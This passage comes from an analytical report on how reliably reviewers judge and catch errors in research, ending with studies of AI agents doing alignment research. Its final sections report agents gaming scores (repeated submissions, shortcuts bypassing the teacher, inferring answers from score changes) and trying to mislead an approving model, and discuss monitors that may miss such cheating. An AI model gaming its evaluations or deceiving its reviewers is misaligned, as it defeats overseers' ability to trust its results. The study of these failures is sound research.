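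Cortes and Lawrence compare the observed 0.55 with 0.50 and conclude that the model fits, but 0.50 is the model's prediction for two single reviewers, and each committee's score was an average over at least three. They also ran a simulation that included the averaging, and it too overestimated the committees' agreement. It predicted that 63% of accepted papers would be accepted again, but only about half were. They note that this gap is within the margin of error.

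The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the reliability of a single score from the correlation between averages of three. A correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of about 0.29, and the 2021 correlation of 0.575 implies about 0.31. On these figures, less than a third of the variation in single scores reflects something that a different committee would also see.

One possible explanation for the model's estimate of half is that reviewers on the same committee influence one another when they discuss a paper. The model would count the resulting agreement as shared quality, and only a second committee could reveal the mistake. Alternatively, the duplicated papers may have happened to vary less in quality than the rest.

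The difference has practical consequences for how many reviewers a paper needs:

| Reviewers per paper | Reliability if one score has 0.50 | Reliability if one score has 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

At 0.29, a conference would need eight reviewers per paper to reach the reliability that the model predicted with three, so the same pool of reviewers could assess fewer than half as many papers.

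Cortes and Lawrence don't think consistency should be the only aim. If mistakes are unavoidable, they would rather the mistakes vary than have every committee reject the same kind of good paper for the same bad reason. This makes sense for authors, who can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, but is less reassuring for a developer that acts on an assessment only once.

### What scores predicted about later citations

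Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted how often other papers had cited the submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

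Part of the contrast may be a statistical effect, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. A rejected paper's score may also have affected where it eventually appeared, if at all, and so how many people read it. Even so, a correlation of 0.22 is weak.

Reviewers also had to say whether each paper might have a major impact, and for accepted papers these answers correlated with citations at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own assessments was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers find easier to use.

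Grant reviewers show a partly similar pattern. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* cites an analysis of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which worse scores went with fewer citations. A reanalysis found that the scores were informative only for the top 2% of applications and almost uninformative for the rest of the top 20%, where most funding decisions fall. Unlike the NeurIPS reviewers, the NIH reviewers seemed to recognise the very best work. Another explanation in the article is that already successful scientists tend to attract both good scores and citations.

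Citations measure influence, and a mistaken alignment paper could be very influential, so these results are weak evidence of whether reviewers can recognise sound work.

### Journals and grant panels

NeurIPS is not unusually inconsistent. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journal review covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single review was 0.34, or 0.23 with more weight given to large studies. The average kappa was 0.17. Agreement tended to be lower in larger studies, which suggests that 0.34 is too high. This may be partly because some small studies were published only because they found high agreement. The kappa of 0.17 is about half the NeurIPS figure, but it measures agreement between individual reviewers, while the NeurIPS figure measures agreement between committees that had each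 pooled several opinions.

Some researchers attribute these low numbers to kappa itself, which can be low despite frequent agreement when nearly all verdicts are the same. For example, if two reviewers each recommend 90% of papers and agree on 84%, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.11. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, used an alternative version of kappa and found that reviewers agreed substantially on which papers to accept, though not on which to reject. The criticism of kappa is fair, but it doesn't affect the NeurIPS finding that half of the accepted papers would change on a rerun, because that finding doesn't depend on the choice of agreement statistic.

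Reviewers of grant applications judge plans instead of finished work. In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues copied the NIH's procedure and had 43 reviewers assess the same group of 25 applications. They found no agreement between reviewers in scores or written critiques. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer consistently gave worse scores to applications with more weaknesses, but reviewers differed in how many weaknesses led to a given score.

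Pier's team also measured how discussion affected agreement among reviewers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. According to slides published by NIH (2017), alpha was 0.08 for reviewers' individual scores. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. So a consensus that one group of reviewers reaches through discussion is poor evidence that another group would reach the same one.

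The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), is observational. It collected almost 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed about 89,000 of them. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the upper end matches what the NeurIPS experiments imply for a single score. The funders used three to five reviewers per application on average, which brought the reliability of the average score to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers.

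Hesselberg and colleagues also examined why reviewers disagreed. Differences in how harsh or generous reviewers were again explained little of the disagreement. Removing every reviewer's general tendency to score high or low would have reduced it by only about 1.5%. Most of it came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Training reviewers to use the scale in the same way is therefore unlikely to help much. Hesselberg and colleagues put more hope in clearer criteria and more time per review, though they expect modest gains from those too.

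Not every study finds low agreement. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, list several estimates of about 0.2 for a single reviewer, but also two studies with much higher agreement. One concerned the Marie Curie Actions, a European fellowship and training programme. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, report that experts agreed closely even before they met. Pina and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the proposals were generally strong.

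If nearly all proposals are strong, reviewers will give nearly all of them high scores, and the scores will be close together whether or not the reviewers can tell the proposals apart. At one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers' scores were closer together than at any of the other three funders, yet the reliability of its reviews was the lowest, at 0.18, because the applications' scores also varied least. Close scores are therefore not necessarily reliable, and a funder that has to choose between applications needs reliable scores.

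### Agreement about conceptual arguments

The closest data on alignment research come from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It was built to test how well language models judge arguments, but it also shows how well people agree. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them, with 2,140 expert ratings. The topics include risks from advanced AI, decision theory and philosophy. Neither an experiment nor a proof can settle these questions, which are much like the conceptual work that worries Carlsmith.

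*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using an earlier, smaller release. Raters score each argument from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. The most important are centrality (how much the position depends on the claim under attack), strength (how far the argument refutes that claim) and an overall score.

One position text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports what someone believes, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critic objects that "all her beliefs are true" is itself partly a moral claim,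 since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Raters don't always agree so closely. In one example, the position was that the state should relocate households to mix ethnic groups evenly, and a critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Four raters scored the objection 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, and they disagreed about whether the position text had already taken it into account.

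Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a ceiling for LMCA of about 0.85. This is the dataset authors' estimate of the correlation between the best possible model ratings and the human ratings, which contain some noise. Two equally noisy human raters would have a lower correlation with each other, about 0.72 (0.85 squared), if their errors were independent. That is still far above the correlation of about 0.29 for a single NeurIPS score.

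It is also far from Baig and colleagues' finding that safety researchers comparing research proposals agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The difference likely has several causes.

LMCA raters have less to judge. They don't have to predict whether a project will succeed or decide whether it matters to the field. A short argument takes them about 5 to 15 minutes to rate, and everything they need is usually on the page.

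The instructions are also unusually precise. A strength of 0.5 means that the argument should halve a reader's confidence in the claims it attacks, and an appeal to authority gets no credit. The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength. At NeurIPS, by contrast, each reviewer decides how to weigh originality against rigour. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that this caused some of the inconsistency and proposed separate scores, which other fields have tried as structured review.

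Raters discuss large disagreements and may revise their scores. To see how much discussion matters, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 arguments and two more rate some of them. The raters first worked independently, then met for seven or eight hours. They were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed. On a combined measure of all the dimensions, their first ratings differed from the final average by between 0.08 and 0.13. Discussion reduced the difference to between 0.06 and 0.07, though the raters had already been fairly close.

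The final figures overstate agreement because each rater's own score is part of the average. There was also only one group of raters. Members of each NIH panel also agreed well after discussion, but different panels did not agree well with each other. Comparing the scores with those of a second group of experts, who used the same instructions and never met the first, would be a much better test.

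The selection of arguments probably raises agreement too. The dataset contains many plainly bad arguments, a large share of them written by language models, and the average overall score is only a little above 0.3. Raters can easily agree that a terrible argument is worse than an excellent one. For example, if arguments and raters each contribute a variance of 1, reliability is 0.50. Adding enough very good and very bad arguments to raise the argument variance to 3 would increase reliability to 0.75 without making the raters any better. Raters also weren't shown where an argument came from, but Cooper and colleagues admit that raters could often guess.

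LMCA relies heavily on a few people. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and most of the other raters helped build the dataset, so they had plenty of time to develop a common understanding of the instructions. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

LMCA does show that experts can agree on how good an argument is without agreeing on its conclusion. In the test with 52 arguments, raters with opposite views on whether an argument's conclusion was correct still ended up with similar ratings of its strength. This should help reviewers check the individual arguments in a safety case, but not reach an overall verdict. Cooper and colleagues chose to rate arguments because conclusions are harder to judge.

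### Whether disagreement is a fault

Experts may also disagree for good reasons. A statistician and a specialist in language models will notice different things in the same paper. An editor might choose them for that reason, since a second reviewer who always agreed with the first would be redundant.

Some evidence supports this view. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more, a difference of less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Specialists may know more about the open debates in their field, although funders may also have sent them the hardest applications. *STRICTA* (2024), a study in which biomedical experts assessed papers, found that differences in prior knowledge were a key source of disagreement. It also found that writing style strongly affected the overall verdict, an influence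 that is harder to defend as expertise. This is a particular concern for automated research, because language models write fluently even when the work is poor.

The LMCA raters often disagreed for more mundane reasons, such as having read a text differently or having guessed carelessly at what share of an argument's claims were correct. Before the discussion, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings in the test and reduced their average distance from the final ratings from 0.123 to 0.077. She also had judgements from language models, but thought they helped much less than checking again. If a reviewer's second look changes the score that much, a good part of the original disagreement can't have come from different expertise. The raters settled most of their large disagreements. The three that remained were about how to interpret a text, how convincing an intuition was, and whether a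 position had already allowed for an objection.

Hesselberg and colleagues argue that too much disagreement is a problem even when all of it is legitimate. They give the analogy of a thermometer whose readings, taken moments apart, differ by 3 °C, which nobody could rely on even if there were a good explanation for the difference.

This applies to errors as well as matters of taste. Suppose only one reviewer in three knows enough to spot a particular flaw in a paper. A panel of three random reviewers will miss it 30% of the time, so if two such panels review the paper, one will catch the flaw and the other will miss it 42% of the time. This can happen even when every reviewer is competent in their own area, because the result depends on who is assigned the paper.

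When reviewers disagree because they know different things, averaging their scores is the wrong response, since two reviewers who missed a flaw would outvote the one who found it. Someone needs to check whether the flaw is real. NeurIPS did something like this with the duplicated papers when it let one committee's discovery of a fatal flaw override the other's acceptance, but it could do so only because two committees had reviewed each paper.

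## Experiments that plant known errors

The simplest way to measure how many errors reviewers miss is to plant the errors, so that experimenters know where they are. Experimenters take a manuscript that a journal has accepted, insert a fixed number of mistakes, send it to reviewers and count how many of the mistakes the reviewers report. That share is the reviewers' sensitivity to the planted errors. If the experimenters also send out an unaltered copy, the objections to it give some idea of the false-alarm rate.

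### Planted errors in medical papers

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the British Medical Journal (BMJ) had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Martyn, one of the experimenters, wrote in *Peer review* (2011), an imaginary dialogue between Socrates and a journal editor, that a few reviewers noticed four or five weaknesses, more noticed one or two, and quite a lot noticed none.

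The experiment mainly tested two reforms: hiding the authors' names from reviewers and making reviewers sign their reports. Neither significantly changed how many weaknesses reviewers found. One group of reviewers didn't know they were in a study, and they did no detectably better or worse than the others, though the groups were small. This is some evidence that the low numbers weren't just due to reviewers making less effort because they knew the exercise was artificial.

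A larger trial at the same journal tested whether training helps reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of randomised trials and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. They all reviewed the first paper, and then one group attended a day-long workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group received no training. The second paper arrived two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

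*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed, so the later averages come from a slightly better group.

| | Control | Self-taught | Workshop |
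|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| Reviewers recommending rejection of the second paper | 76% | 92% | 84% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error out of nine. By the third paper, the gap between trained and untrained reviewers had shrunk, and it was no longer significant after adjusting for reviewers' initial performance. Other trials have also been disappointing. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback had no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, although the estimate was imprecise. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

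A review can also be useful without catching errors, for instance by making a paper clearer. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat whether a review helps the author and whether it catches a known error as separate questions that need different evidence.

### From missed errors to wrong verdicts

Most reviewers in the training trial correctly recommended rejection. In the control group, 76% rejected the second paper despite finding only about two of its nine major errors. But a reviewer has nine chances to notice something in a paper with nine major errors. If each error has an independent 30% chance of detection, only 4% of reviewers will miss all nine (0.7^9), while 70% will miss the error in a paper that has just one. An otherwise careful alignment paper whose test questions leaked into the training data is more like the paper with one error.

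Reviewers might catch more than 30% of errors in papers that have only one, because those who have found enough errors to reject a paper may not list the rest. The BMJ reviewers may also have tried less hard because they were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study. But some looked up the papers, realised that errors had been added and searched harder. Schroter and colleagues doubt that these effects were large enough to invalidate the results.

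Neither experiment included an unaltered paper, so neither measured false alarms. This makes the higher rejection rates after training hard to interpret. The trained reviewers reported more of the planted errors, so they had probably become more discerning. But learning to find faults could also make people harsher towards sound papers, and the training experiment couldn't have detected that.

### Contradictions that nobody planted

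Planted errors may differ from the ones researchers actually make. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) used a published study of stem-cell treatment for heart failure that already contained dozens of contradictions. One table gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. The stem-cell study had passed peer review and, after critics complained, a second statistical review.

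Cole and colleagues asked 260 people to check a paper's tables and figures for discrepancies. The paper had 39. On average, people found 4.7% of them, and 62% of people found none.

Half the participants were medical students and the median reading time was 20 minutes, so this wasn't a fair test of experienced reviewers. Still, participants who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5% of the errors. Lack of expertise can't fully explain the low rate, since checking a percentage takes only arithmetic. Many participants said they had been thinking about the conclusions or comparing the two groups of patients, and only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the first two tables. Software could do much of this checking.

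Some discrepancies were far harder to notice than others. Only 18% of participants noticed the easiest one, and none of the 260 noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart-failure scale that runs from 1 to 4. If every participant had had a 4.7% chance of spotting each discrepancy, the chance of all 260 missing that one would have been about 4 in a million.

Participants differed a lot too, and one found 26 of the 39. They also found two discrepancies that Cole and colleagues had missed in their own long analysis. This gives some support to the suggestion in Martyn's dialogue that a journal's thousands of readers act as further reviewers. But readers can only build a full list if they tell one another what they find, and internal research at an AI company has far fewer readers.

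### How much three reviewers miss together

Suppose each reviewer catches 30% of serious flaws, roughly the rate at the BMJ. If three reviewers miss flaws independently of one another, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.7^3, or about 34%. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the second and third reviewers catch almost nothing that the first missed, and the chance approaches 70%.

Out of 1,000 papers, 200 are flawed, and reviewers pass between 69 and 140 of those. Even if they also pass all 800 sound papers, 8% to 15% of the papers they pass will be flawed.

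Reviewers don't have to influence one another to miss the same things. Suppose half of the flaws are easy, so that each reviewer catches 55% of them, and half are hard, so that each catches 5%. The average is still 30%, but extra reviewers help much less:

| Reviewers | Flaws missed if all are equally hard to spot | Flaws missed if half are easy and half hard | Flaws missed if reviewers share all blind spots |
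|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 47% | 70% |
| 10 | 3% | 30% | 70% |

The evidence favours something like the middle case. In the training trial, reviewers spotted biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. Over 60% of reviewers who rejected the papers noticed it, compared with under 40% of the rest. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about the context of a study.

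In the middle case, who the reviewers are matters more than how many there are. Replacing one of the three with a specialist who catches half of the hard flaws, and as many of the easy ones as the others do, would cut the share missed from 47% to 27%, slightly lower than with ten ordinary reviewers. If training for human approval mostly removes the easy flaws from AI-written papers, three ordinary reviewers would miss closer to 86% of the remaining flaws.

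### Errors that passed review at recent conferences

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 references to nonexistent or garbled sources in papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found these references in 53, about 1%. Its staff checked each reference the software flagged. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. Ansari also cites an analysis that found more than 50 invented references in submissions to ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Those papers were still under review, but some already had scores of 8 out of 10.

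Ansari argues that the references escaped notice because they looked plausible. Some did look plausible, such as those with a working link to a real but different paper. But one listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another credited John Smith and Jane Doe. A simpler explanation is that hardly any reviewers check the reference list. Authors can also edit a paper after acceptance, so some of the references may not have been there when the reviewers read it.

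These counts can't show what share of invented references reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many the submissions contained. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions and accepted about a quarter. If 240 submissions had invented references and reviewers ignored the problem, about 59 would have been accepted, which is close to the number found. But if 2,000 had them, reviewers must have rejected nearly all of those submissions. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which found invented references in accepted papers at the ACL conferences on language technology, has the same limitation because rejected papers are generally not public and access to the reviews is restricted.

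An invented reference suggests that a paper's authors didn't check what a language model had written for them, and a reader might reasonably wonder what else they left unchecked. It doesn't mean that the paper's results are wrong.

SPOT, a collection of 83 papers, contains more serious errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to test whether language models can find mistakes in papers. The papers' original authors acknowledged all 91 errors, retracting or withdrawing papers over 32 of them and issuing corrections for the other 59. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that newer models catch more than half of the equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers.

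SPOT shows that serious errors get into the literature, but it is little help in estimating how often. Some of its papers are preprints that their authors withdrew, so not all had passed peer review. Son and colleagues also included only errors that somebody had noticed, that the authors had admitted, and that a reader could see in the paper itself without outside data or code. As a result, 37 of the 91 errors are faulty equations or proofs, and only two concern the set-up of an experiment. This gap matters for alignment research, because a bug in the code or a leak in the training data may not be visible in the write-up.

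A collection like SPOT could still help measure human review. An experimenter could mix the flawed papers with sound ones, give them to reviewers who hadn't seen them, and count the errors found and the false alarms. Most SPOT papers contain only one known error, which makes the task closer to ordinary reviewing than a paper with nine would.

### What an alignment version would need

Few studies measure how well people detect known errors in alignment papers, and the medical figures are a poor substitute. Clinical trials follow a familiar design, and specialists agree that biased randomisation is a fault. An alignment paper may test for deception with a new method, so reviewers have no standard list of faults. But researchers inside a company can read the code, rerun the experiment and spend days on an important result, whereas BMJ reviewers had only the manuscript and spent about two hours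 on it. The detection rate in alignment could therefore be well above or well below 30%. The finding that some errors are much harder to spot than others probably applies to alignment better than the rate does.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment with two teams. One would prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a body of research papers, and the other would try to find them with help from agents. The researchers would record the type and severity of the errors the second team misses and compare review methods. The hidden errors could include flaws in how several results fit together, which the medical experiments couldn't test because they used single manuscripts.

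The experimenters would need material whose correct answers they know, as in Carlsmith's string theory example. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using work that a specialist can judge but a non-specialist can't, or finished research too recent to be in the agent's training data.

Scorers would have to check every objection that didn't match a planted error. The papers would probably contain natural errors too, and a reviewer who found one would appear to have raised a false alarm. Cole and colleagues' participants, for example, found two discrepancies that the experimenters didn't know about.

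Errors that an agent hides on purpose may also differ from its honest mistakes, which are the main concern of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues. An agent can only hide an error that it recognises as one. An experimenter in the 1880s could have planted an arithmetical mistake in a physics paper about the aether, but would not have thought of the aether itself as the error. Good results in the two-team experiment would therefore be reassuring about known kinds of mistake, but much less so about mistaken beliefs that the agents and reviewers share.

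Such an experiment would also take a lot of expert time. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new way of reviewing raises detection from 30% to 40%, using papers with one planted error each. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the developer would need about 350 reviews under each method. At two hours per review, that is 1,400 hours, not including reviews of sound papers to measure false alarms. Planting several errors in each paper would take less time, but reviewers might again stop listing errors once they had found enough to reject the paper.

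## What people found when they checked AI-produced research

Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would plant errors in AI-written research. Several groups have already checked AI-produced research that contains only the agents' own faults. Nobody has a complete list of those faults, so we can't calculate a detection rate from these cases, but they show what goes wrong and which kinds of check find it.

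### Nine agents and a single score

The AARs in Anthropic's study of April 2026 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model when the only available teacher is a less capable one. It is a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen and colleagues had a small model teach one about eight times larger to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

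gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing findings and code, recovered 97% in five days. Anthropic puts the cost of the agents' 800 combined hours of work at about $18,000, or $22 per hour.

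The 97% came from a hidden test. The correct answers stayed on a separate server that returned only scores, but the agents could submit as often as they liked. Unlimited submissions remove much of a hidden test's value, because an agent can keep whatever happens to score well. The transfer results are better evidence. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chatbot replies and applied them to judging maths answers and computer code, changing only the settings. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on code, about twice what the best human-tuned method recovered on code. The other recovered 75% on maths but made the student worse on code.

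Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. The gain was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so Anthropic has apparently not tested the method behind the 97% in this way. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the larger model's own judgements badly, having tried only one way of doing so. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

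Anthropic disqualified entries that gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others sorted solutions by which language model had written them, retrained a model many times and kept the version that scored best by chance, or worked out correct answers from changes in the score. The agents found new tricks after the researchers patched the system.

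Wen and colleagues had set aside test questions that were harder or came from a different source, which should catch a method that only works on familiar data. Some of the tricks still passed because the same patterns held in the new questions. Someone had to look at how a method worked, as well as its score, to find out that it had bypassed the teacher.

Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than devising those solutions would have. That supports Leike's claim that judging alignment research is easier than producing it, at least for a problem with a numerical score and methods built from familiar ideas. Wen and colleagues expect agents that optimise only for results to produce ideas that are harder to verify, and they can't say how many tricks they failed to notice.

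### Ten alignment failures

The second AAR study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered more ordinary alignment work. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on reducing one kind of misbehaviour at a time in small open models. The ten kinds included sycophancy, deception, invented facts, and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An agent wrote a description of its training method, which the system froze before any results came in. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the scores and tried again. This went on for up to 48 hours and produced 1,601 methods.

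For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model on three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of how much of the gap to a perfect result they closed. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40% (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1), where an ordinary average would give 57%. A method that brings no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving the model on only the easiest one.

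The winning methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). Reward hacking means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. Chen and colleagues then relied on a series of checks, few of which involved a person reading the research.

| Check | Who or what did it | Result | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting the benchmarks | People, reading about 25 questions and 25 model answers for each | Admitted only benchmarks that seemed to measure the intended behaviour | Faults in the questions they didn't read, and misbehaviour that no benchmark covers |
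| Approving the code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 | Blocked methods that it judged to break the rules | Violations that it didn't recognise |
| Held-out benchmark | A hidden test | The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures | The same failure arising from a different cause |
| Simulated conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both auditor and judge | Less misbehaviour in almost every comparison | Misbehaviour that the judge overlooks |
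| Trying the methods on larger models | The hidden test and the audit again | Gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Effects on much larger models |
| General ability | Three public tests | No significant loss | Moderate losses, and abilities outside the tests |
| Search for cheating | A monitoring model, with Claude Opus 4.8 confirming | 39 of the 1,601 attempts | Cheating that the monitor missed |

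Chen and colleagues describe this kind of research as comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. This is only partly true, since people chose the benchmarks and language models graded many of the free-form answers.

Some hidden tests were also more demanding than others. Chen and colleagues deliberately matched each test to the cause of misbehaviour that the agents had worked on. For example, a model may lie because it is under pressure or because somebody tells it to, and they tested a fix for lying under pressure only under other kinds of pressure. The hidden test for power-seeking used different text-adventure games from the same collection. The one for deception was more convincing because it used a separate benchmark.

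The simulated conversations were a more independent test, because the auditor invented new scenarios and nobody had used the results to choose between methods. However, the auditor, the judge and the agents were all Claude models. If they all misidentify sycophancy in the same way, the agents could train a model to match that mistake and the judge would pass it. There is no sign that this happened, but the audit would probably miss it. Anthropic calls such audits proxies for misbehaviour in real use. It also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

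The check on general ability was the coarsest. A method failed only if a model's score on knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following fell so far that its margin of error no longer overlapped the untrained model's. This required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, even though each lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

Any one of those drops could be noise, but if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The scores weren't fully independent, since some methods started from the same model, but the loss is probably real. Chen and colleagues report the drops openly and say that the check rules out a collapse but not a decline. They write in the abstract that the methods preserved general capability, and in the blog version that the methods "largely" did. Someone who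 saw only that all ten passed would not have noticed the pattern.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best set closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Chen and colleagues rejected any data that made the model better at recognising tests, which Leike had to consider as another explanation for Anthropic's improving audit results. But the agent was optimising for the same audit used to measure the 65%, and that audit covered only the ten failures, far fewer than Anthropic's full training has to address.

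### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea. For all seven failures they tackled, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for 6.4 hours on average.

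The researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, whereas each team of agents had about 150 scored attempts per failure. This matters a lot because an idea that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero overall. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. A researcher who had seen those results might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

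Picking the best of 150 attempts also inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and random error moved each score by about 3 points, the top one would score roughly 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They read the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding training hardware, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, the same as about six and a half hours of one researcher's time. For that price, the agents produced about 150 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them.

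A person can still learn something from reading a few of the agents' methods. The best human idea and the best agent method for deception used the same principle. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it already gives without pressure. This makes the agents' result easier to believe, because an expert arrived at the same mechanism separately. It also suggests that the agents were searching efficiently among known approaches, since for each failure they mostly converged on those that dominate the published literature.

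### Cheating in the August study

A monitoring model read the record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. They flagged 39 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data to resemble a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the model that approved proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

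Resubmitting a method is a fairly mild form of cheating. Repeating an experiment is good practice when a researcher reports every result, and the problem is keeping only the best one. Attempts to mislead a reviewer are more worrying for anyone who plans to rely on AI reviewers, even at a rate of eight in 1,601.

The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught. If the monitor caught half of all cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be nearly 5%. The researchers in the April study had not foreseen any of the tricks their agents used, and a monitor may be less likely to flag a trick that nobody has described to it. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent could be harder to catch.

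### When people graded the work themselves

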